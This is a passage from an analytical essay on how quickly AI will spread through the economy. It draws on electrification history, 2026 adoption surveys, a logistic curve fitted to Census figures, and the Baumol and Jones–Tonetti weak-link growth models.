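The layout of the buildings explains this. According to HNN, a history website, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked several floors around the engine, which turned all the drive belts at the same speed. Many firms first added electricity to this arrangement, using one motor for each group of machines and keeping many of the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work flowed much as before. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor,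 arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and management methods, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked.

David estimated that electricity first supplied half of factory power around 1920, about forty years after the first generating stations. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his paper, productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated by five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929, which David linked to the installation of electric motors.

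The history of electricity shows that a technology can be available for twenty years with almost no visible effect on national output and still turn out to be very important. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI will stay unimportant. They are also poor evidence for a lasting plateau, because electricity's delay ended in a surge in productivity.

The history of electrification doesn't prove that AI needs forty years. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, and power companies had to string wires across the country. Most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives this as one reason for AI's unusually fast adoption, along with the ease of typing or speaking to it. The timing of the productivity surge from electricity also depended on more than technology. David and Wright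 (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, stress how electrification combined with new management methods and with economic conditions in the 1920s, and find differences in how the United States, Britain and Japan adopted it.

It is also unclear which event in AI corresponds to the opening of the first power stations. If it is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then 2026 corresponds to about 1885, and the halfway point would come around 2061. If it is the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, the present corresponds to 1895 and the halfway point moves to 2051. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but would give equal weight to two other episodes. One is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and the other is the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which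 ended disappointingly early. If AI follows the information technology boom, its productivity gains would be modest even after a long wait.

### Whether AI could clear its own path

According to Sarma and colleagues, the main argument for rapid diffusion is that AI might help with its own introduction, which no past technology could do. Very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, help to redesign its offices, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their deployment. Past technologies such as electricity, which could not redesign a factory, would then be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

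Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the systems, so better system design will not remove them. This argument is persuasive for laws, liability and trials on human subjects. A hospital that needs a regulator's approval will still need it however good the software is. The argument is weaker for tacit knowledge and reorganisation. An AI that sat in on meetings, read the office mail and asked questions could learn much of what a new employee learns, if the staff allowed it.

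One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that some barriers can fall very fast. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly cite this as proof that access does not mean use. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the thinking model automatically, because users no longer had to change their habits to use it.

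Software also seems to spread faster than machinery. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think the popular chart of this record is misleading, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with services such as Spotify that at first required an invitation. They also point out that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work, and write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what.

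They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the 1990s people adopted the internet gradually, learning as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. Now everyone has to decide at once whether to use each new capability, which in their view is why adoption feels so much faster than it is.

A third objection is that AI can spread even if slow companies never learn to use it, because faster competitors can take their customers. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI may improve itself without people adopting it any faster. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post about Citadel's argument, alludes in its title to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms drive out old ones. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber as a precedent, since it disregarded taxi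 laws and grew anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to work partly in the other direction, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and firms fear lawsuits and angry customers. Which force is stronger will vary by industry. New firms can easily enter software or advertising, but they cannot easily replace a public school, a court or a hospital. Even where entry is easy, displacing established firms takes time. A newcomer that starts with 1 percent of a market and increases its share by half each year needs almost ten years to reach 50 percent.

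### How much change "normal" allows

Some readers take the word "normal" to mean that little will happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the guide that the word caused confusion. They write that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They restate their core thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can influence each link. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological.

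The weak claim does not support the forecast of decades on its own, because a process with many steps can still take only a few years. The forecast also depends on how strongly each speed limit holds, which is an empirical question, and on the choices people make. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction, and they want regulation to help keep people in control. If governments and firms chose speed instead, the forecast could fail even if the causal explanation was right.

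Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is completely right, a decisive transition could still happen. They compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, which was itself a decisive transition. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced and people mainly supervise it, and they say they do not know what comes after that. Their argument therefore supports a long period without a decisive transition much better than it supports the claim that one will never happen.

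### The dispute with the authors of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* two weeks before the essay appeared. In its scenario, a company automates AI research inside its own laboratory and quickly reaches superintelligence. Alexander later wrote a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who answered parts of it in the September 2025 guide. They declined to respond point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other.

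Alexander thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, and he was surprised that the essay barely mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

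Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about the limits of human ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the uncertainty is inherent in the events. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are as good at it as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, and not their biology, so advances in AI will often improve human forecasts too. This disagreement may not settle how fast AI spreads, because firms would have a strong reason to adopt an AI that merely equalled a good professional but worked faster and could run in a million copies.

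In reply to *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasting is meaningful only within the worldview of *AI 2027*. They also think that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, and cite a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo accepted. But if social effects are that hard to predict, Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast that AI will take decades to spread is also less certain than it sounds.

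Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a position between the two views can be consistent, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. Their doubt seems too strong. AI could transform software and AI research within a few years and still take thirty years to change hospitals and schools, because different things limit the speed of change in those fields. The two groups agree on some policy questions, and in September 2025 they were preparing a joint statement of what they agreed on.

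### Criticism and restatements in 2026

A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them about work but not about danger. On work, he cited average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. On danger, he pointed to cyberattacks and biological risks that emerge from AI systems without their developers foreseeing them, and he thought this could justify extraordinary government action.

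Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had always made two separate arguments. Their forecast of slow economic change depends on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares its defences. They noted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Even if AI spreads slowly, it could therefore shift the distribution of power while the economy looks ordinary, as in the case of Karnofsky's surveillance system.

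*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, covers much of the same ground as Alexander's reply, with another year of evidence. It also says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

In July 2026 Narayanan restated the thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. He said the framework is correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, but that he was not especially worried about that prospect (Narayanan, 2026). The 2025 guide gave this condition less prominence. It put the exception in a footnote, and its main text presented the framework as holding even if AI began to improve itself.

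### Adoption in 2026

Both sides can find support in the adoption figures, partly because the figures measure different things.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they have recently used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both discussed the results in August 2026. The share answering yes to the same question rose from about 18 to about 22 percent in eight months. That is quick growth for a whole economy, but nearly four in five firms were still not using AI. The share gives a plumber with two employees the same weight as a bank with fifty thousand, and it does not distinguish a firm that once asked a chatbot to polish a letter from one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

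*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting company McKinsey, found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This is what slow diffusion would look like, with companies adopting AI before they reorganise to profit from it. It could also be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on new methods before the gains appear. The profit question is crude, though, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1 percent of profit to 10 percent would give the same answer in both years. Managers also may not know the true figure in either year.

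Survey estimates of AI use at work depend heavily on wording. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* puts the share of American employees who use AI at work at 40 percent in 2025, twice the share in 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025 in which 21 percent of workers said that AI does at least some of their work, up from 16 percent a year before. The first figure is almost double the second because using AI at work is a much lower bar than having it do part of the job.

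The figures that best support rapid diffusion come from AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that growth slowed sharply after the first two months, with about 200 million users a year later, but the slowdown evidently did not last. A weekly count includes anyone who asks even one question, at home or at work, so it measures how many people use ChatGPT at all.

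Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence of use, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion, about double its 2025 level. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is about $105 billion, or roughly a third of 1 percent of American output, and many of the customers are abroad. Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely AI has spread, since a small number of software companies can spend a great deal, and some of them are spending their investors' money.

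None of these figures measures how much work people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an older study that tried to measure this. It found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percent, which amounts to saving a quarter of the time wherever people used AI. It also found that generative AI had reached 40 percent of adults within two years, while the personal computer had reached 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive and that its buyers may have used it for many more hours. They think AI adoption could even be slower, depending on the measure.

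### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people know the technology, quickly once many do, and slowly again when only the most reluctant remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where F is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the share at which adoption finally stops, m is the moment when adoption is halfway to that ceiling, and r sets the speed. If every firm eventually adopts, K is 1, and the formula becomes

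ln(F / (1 − F)) = r(t − m).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a firm uses AI, and it rises by r every year. The log odds are −1.52 at 18 percent (odds of 0.18/0.82) and −1.27 at 22 percent (0.22/0.78). That increase of 0.25 took two thirds of a year, so r is about 0.38 a year. Going from 10 to 90 percent of firms raises the log odds by 4.39, which takes roughly 12 years at that rate. The curve passes 50 percent a little over three years after the second survey and 90 percent about nine years after it.

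Small changes to the assumptions move this result a long way.

| Assumption | Time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 18 and 22 percent, all firms eventually adopt | 12 years |
| True figures were 19 and 21 percent | 23 years |
| True figures were 17 and 23 percent | 8 years |
| Only half of all firms ever adopt | 9 years |
| Same figures on a Gompertz curve | 17 years |

A logistic curve can be fitted perfectly to any two points, so the fit is no evidence that adoption follows one. An error of one percentage point in each survey could change the estimate from 12 years to 8 or 23. The ceiling is also a guess. If half of all firms never find a use for AI, adoption finishes sooner but stops at 50 percent. The Gompertz curve in the last row is another S-shape, with a longer tail of late adopters. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits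 it to the spread of several technologies and finds the fastest growth for language models. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few formal models of AI's diffusion, so researchers have little basis for choosing between such curves. All of the curves assume that r stays constant, although better systems could raise it and new laws could lower it.

The yes-or-no question is a deeper problem, because it makes AI look further along than electricity was at a similar stage. Putting David's figures into the same formula, with 5 percent of factory power in 1899 and 50 percent in 1920, gives an r of 0.14 and about 31 years from 10 to 90 percent. AI seems to be spreading more than twice as fast, but David's figures give the share of power that came from electric motors, whereas the Census counts any firm that uses AI at all. If David had counted every factory with at least one electric lamp, his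 figure for 1899 would have been higher. The closest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours, and the estimate for August 2024, 0.5 to 3.5 percent, is too wide to use even as the first point on a curve.

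## How hard-to-automate tasks hold back growth

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow and reorganised itself perfectly, growth might stay near its old rate, because the economy also depends on work that AI does badly. Economists have known of this problem since the 1960s and have recently tried to estimate how much it will limit AI's effect on growth. Their estimates depend heavily on one number that nobody has measured directly.

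### Baumol's horn players

The economist William Baumol described the problem in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour from its five players, and they can't reduce that by playing faster or dropping a player. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce more each year, and their wages rise accordingly. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or fewer people will become musicians. The quintet therefore costs more every year, although it takes the same amount of labour.

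If factory productivity and wages grow by 2 percent a year, the price of the quintet's performance, measured in factory goods, rises about sevenfold in a century. Whether people also spend a larger share of their income on music depends on how much they cut back as the price rises. If they keep buying nearly as much, spending shifts towards work whose productivity grows slowly. Economists call this rise in cost and spending share the Baumol effect. Hospitals, schools and care homes contribute more to it than concerts do.

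Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all workers make goods, the other half provide care, and people always want one unit of care with each unit of goods. Productivity rises by 4 percent a year in goods and not at all in care. Total output grows by 2 percent a year at first. But making goods takes fewer and fewer workers, and the rest move into care, so growth falls to 0.8 percent after 35 years and below 0.1 percent after a century. By then each goods worker makes about fifty times as much as at the start, but total output has not quite doubled.

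Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Electrification, the combustion engine and the internet did not lift American growth above its long-run rate of 2 percent a year. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones also raised a gloomier possibility, that growth would have slowed without those inventions and AI is only the next one that keeps it at 2 percent.

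### Output as a chain of tasks

Recent models treat production as a chain of tasks in which one weak link can spoil the whole. Michael Kremer built a model of this kind in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The shuttle was destroyed because cold weather had made its O-rings, which are small rubber seals, brittle.

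A single job can also be a chain of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task approach to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks at a pace the modeller sets. If AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, growth can explode. Otherwise, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded, even if AI replaces people in generating ideas.

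*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed version. In its model, machines and people improve at different rates, and firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply. Unless otherwise dated, the results below come from version 0.4 (29 March 2026), which Jones and Tonetti call preliminary.

Their production function, slightly simplified, is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

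where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task replaces another. Within a single task, machines can replace people completely. But with σ below 1, no task can fully replace another, so all of them are essential.

The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, it is about −2.3. A task that machines perform in very large quantities therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, which depends almost entirely on the scarce tasks.

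This lets us calculate the most AI could add by perfecting some tasks and leaving the rest unchanged. Let s be the share of total costs now spent on the tasks AI perfects.

1. In a competitive economy, the cost share of any group of tasks equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. The tasks that AI leaves alone therefore make up 1 − s of the sum.
2. AI becomes infinitely productive at its own tasks. Because the exponent is negative, their term falls to zero.
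3. Only the remaining tasks' term is left, so the new sum is 1 − s times the old one.
4. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), which gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite, free software would raise output by about 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI perfects half of the work people are now paid for, roughly all cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so this work accounts for about one third, and output would rise by 19 percent. (They print 18 percent, but their formula gives 19.) If AI perfected tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, output would be 3.6 times as high.

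A one-time increase of 3.6 times equals about 65 years of growth at 2 percent. If it were spread over 65 years on top of ordinary growth, the economy would grow at about 4 percent a year, the borderline case between an ordinary century and a transition.

The formula also assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. In the cognitive example, half of all labour becomes free. If those people all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48 percent rather than 19. In the 95 percent example, if the last 5 percent of tasks all need people, about thirteen times as much labour could move into them, and output would rise nearly fiftyfold. That is an upper limit, since few accountants would make good nurses and the new nurses would need hospitals to work in. But over several decades many people would retrain or choose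 other careers, so 3.6 is probably too low for that case. Jones and Tonetti do let labour move between tasks in their simulations of the future.

### How much depends on σ

The table gives new output as a multiple of old output, for different values of σ and with no movement of labour.

| Share of costs in the tasks AI perfects | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
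| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software, because a small sector can't add much at any value in the table, but it matters more than anything else for very broad automation. Reaching 20 times today's output would take about 150 years of growth at 2 percent, and reaching 8,000 times would take about 450. At σ = 1 or above, perfecting a single task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti reasonably treat that as a sign that σ is below 1, since nobody thinks free software would make the world infinitely rich. But this argument doesn't help choose between 0.3 and 0.75.

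They base their value of σ on studies of a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy. This elasticity must be higher than σ, because firms facing expensive labour can also automate more tasks. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that argues for an average of 0.3, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. Each estimate, if correct, sets an upper limit on σ. That limit is 0.3 if Gechert and colleagues are right, but σ could be well above 0.3 if the true elasticity is nearer 0.7. If σ were 0.7, output in the 95 percent case would multiply by about 1,100.

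The elasticity may also rise over time. A hospital that cannot find enough night nurses has no good alternative this year, but in twenty years it might reorganise care so that it needs fewer. Estimates from past data capture some of this adjustment, but perhaps not all.

The other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a much larger share of their money on it as prices fell. The share fell instead, as the model predicts when σ is below 1.

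This supports a low σ but doesn't give a precise value. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed list of uses, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would cut its share of income by a factor of more than a hundred. The actual share fell by less than a third from its peak, because firms kept finding new uses for computers. Falling prices lowered the share while new uses raised it, and σ governs only the effect of prices.

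Later presentations of the work appear to use a different value of σ. Conversable Economist reports an example from Jones's summer 2026 article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That matches σ = 0.2, which the blog Bayesian Investor also attributes to the model. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent. In his May slides, Jones used a simpler rule, that infinite software would make people 2 percent richer because software is 2 percent of GDP, which is correct only if σ is 0.5. At that value, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 100 percent.

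### Estimates for the next decade

Real systems are not infinitely productive, and the best-known forecast of their effect is much lower than any of these ceilings. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that firms could profitably use AI in 4.6 percent of economic activity within ten years, and that it would cut costs there by about 14 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year that some of his empirical choices were too pessimistic, and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

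Acemoglu's forecast dates from May 2024 and relies on experiments with early chatbots and on guesses about which tasks firms would find worth automating. AI agents can now do much work that he had reason to exclude. Doubling both of his inputs would quadruple the gain, but it would still be under 0.3 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's figure matches the recent rise in American productivity growth, although AI may not be the main cause.

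Software development shows on a small scale how hard-to-automate tasks can limit output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

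The figures fit the weak-link model well if coding makes up about half the cost of a release. At σ = 0.3, 180 percent more coding produces 30 percent more releases, and even infinitely fast coding would produce only 35 percent more. But 180 percent is the top of a range, and developers may instead be making many small changes of little value, or working on larger projects they have yet to release.

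### What automation contributed after 1950

To predict how automation will affect growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured what it has done so far. They studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital cannot explain, and split its growth into two parts:

productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

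General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that affects all tasks equally. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income. The authors estimate that general improvement was at most −0.1 percent a year, which implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The estimate for general improvement is so low partly because the official data already exclude gains from better education. The authors also suggest that today's graduates are probably little better than those of 1950 at writing essays or doing matrix algebra without a computer.

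A firm gains nothing when it first automates a task, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points faster each year, it will be twice the worker's after twenty years.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half the later growth in retail and software, and 57 percent in car making. This suggests that improving an AI system at work it already does well would add little to growth, and much less than extending it to work that only people can do now.

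These results depend on estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool of the share of tasks that machines perform. No official statistics record this share, and a team of research assistants would have needed a long time to assemble the figures from books and articles. The tool listed at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. The averages for private business were 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. These figures imply that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

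It is hard to know how accurate this is, partly because the count depends on how finely the tool divides a job and every task has equal weight. The printed instructions for the car industry even have the tool consider the fraction of farms that have automated a task. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

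The error could largely undo the case that automation drove most growth. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum margin by which machines outpaced people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. Freezing automation in 1950 removes at least 57 percent of productivity growth if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, it removes 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen.

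### Growth over the next century and beyond

In their model of the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks, which raises output again. The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks left to automate.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Income that goes to owners of capital | Growth in the long run |
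|---|---|---|
| Machines never take over some of them | Falls towards zero | Falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year |
| Machines take over all of them by some date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes |
| Their share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Settles at about 36 percent | Can be steady or explosive, depending on the strength of the feedback |

A plateau lasts only if people keep some tasks permanently. In that case, machines eventually do everything else almost for free, nearly all income goes to the people doing the remaining work, and living standards grow only 0.5 percent a year, doubling about every 139 years. The 0.5 percent is based on the authors' judgement that people improve slowly, not on a measurement. The authors suggest several tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia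 through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

One run of the model assumes that AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy resembles the computer industry |
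|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13 percent higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Explosion | Only if machines take over every task, and not for at least 75 years | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

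If AI continues past trends, growth stays close to its historical rate for the rest of this century. Growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. People living in 2080 therefore could not tell from growth statistics whether they were on a permanent plateau or in the slow early part of a growth explosion.

The computer-industry simulation describes a decisive transition, even with weak links. American income per person has not grown by an average of 4.2 percent a year in the 2020s, so the simulation is better understood as a forecast of the forty years after such a transition begins than as a forecast for particular dates.

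These numbers have changed from version to version. The January version put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, and the March version put it at 13 percent. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February seminar, reports that full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. In Jones's May slides, growth climbs gradually from 2 to 3 percent if AI continues past trends, and reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast simulation. The slow projection has barely changed, but the fast one is much more sensitive to revisions.

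The distant future is more sensitive still. When the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero, steady long-run growth is

g = Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from output through ideas back to output. Jones and Tonetti set n at 1 percent a year and calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slow simulation, which gives eventual growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy would take a very long time to approach it. With Φ at 0.9 the answer is 9 percent, and with Φ at 1 or more growth explodes. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give no long-run growth for any Φ below 1.

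The paper also gives a shortcut for estimating Φ from the rate of automation. By this estimate, automation at half of ChatGPT's rate would reduce Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the economy is heading for 19 percent growth or will never exceed its historical range.

Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that it would be a mistake to consider a change small because it takes thirty years. He also warns that weak links could delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers.

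### Whether growth could explode despite weak links

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth using a model that can also include bottlenecks. In the model, progress in one sector helps researchers in others, as better chips help people who write software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

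Output can't become infinite, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in the weak-link model when machines take over tasks quickly, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. With Φ = 1, the shortcut formula gives a threshold of about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks automated each year, close to the 1.7 percent that ChatGPT estimated for the past. Both models leave open whether AI will speed up the automation of the hardest tasks or only of the easy ones.

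*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) suggests why the hard tasks might not stay hard. In its model, machines improve at a task by collecting data from doing it. When tasks are complements (σ below 1), the paper finds that investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and automation advances quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. A scarce task is expensive, so firms have the most to gain from learning to automate it. This mechanism is plausible for warehouse work, where each attempt yields useful data, but less convincing for delicate negotiations, which are rare, private and different each time.

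Trammell and Korinek give some support to the weak-link view. They find that automating research without also automating production might not be enough to transform growth. Even if machines did all the research, the economy would still need to be able to build what they design.

Pascual Restrepo questions whether every task is a weak link. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from work it could grow without. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quotes his definition, under which a bottleneck task must respond to unlimited growth in output either by growing without limit too or by becoming so scarce that the value of one more unit grows without limit. Energy is probably a bottleneck, but horn music probably isn't, because people could become far richer in everything else while the amount of horn music stayed the same.

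Restrepo's distinction challenges the basic structure of the production function above, which makes every task a bottleneck when σ is below 1. If people kept only work like playing in Baumol's quintet, their tasks might become very expensive without slowing the rest of the economy. But the distinction doesn't establish which tasks are bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that some physical tasks may be. If machines could never do even one such task at any price, the economy would still need human labour, however much computing power it had.

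### Whether past automation is a good guide

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical work but doubts it can predict the effects of AI. An economist could have written down all the main parts of the model ten years ago. In the model, ideas improve every task in the same general way, whereas companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. AI might change how discovery works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work.

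The point about directed research is weaker than it looks, because firms had the same incentive to automate expensive tasks after 1950, and the historical rate of automation already includes the results. Digital workers pose a harder problem. The model can represent them as machines that do a task in place of people, but only if the machines' productivity in that task rises fast enough, and seventy years of data on tractors and spreadsheets are little help in predicting how fast it will rise. Coey also grants that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

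One of Coey's suggestions is that AI could make people more productive in the hard tasks, which could raise growth even if AI never replaces them there. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, but a nurse may do the job better with a good AI diagnostic assistant. If AI raised the productivity of people in the remaining tasks by 2 percent a year instead of the assumed 0.5, growth on the permanent plateau would be much like that of the twentieth century.

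### Robots

According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the dispute depends entirely on when robots will be able to do general physical work. The blog's author expects them to match a typical person around 2030, because AI systems now apply what they learn on one task to others. He or she also expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On that view, AI would outperform people by about 2030 at every task on the authors' list that growth requires.

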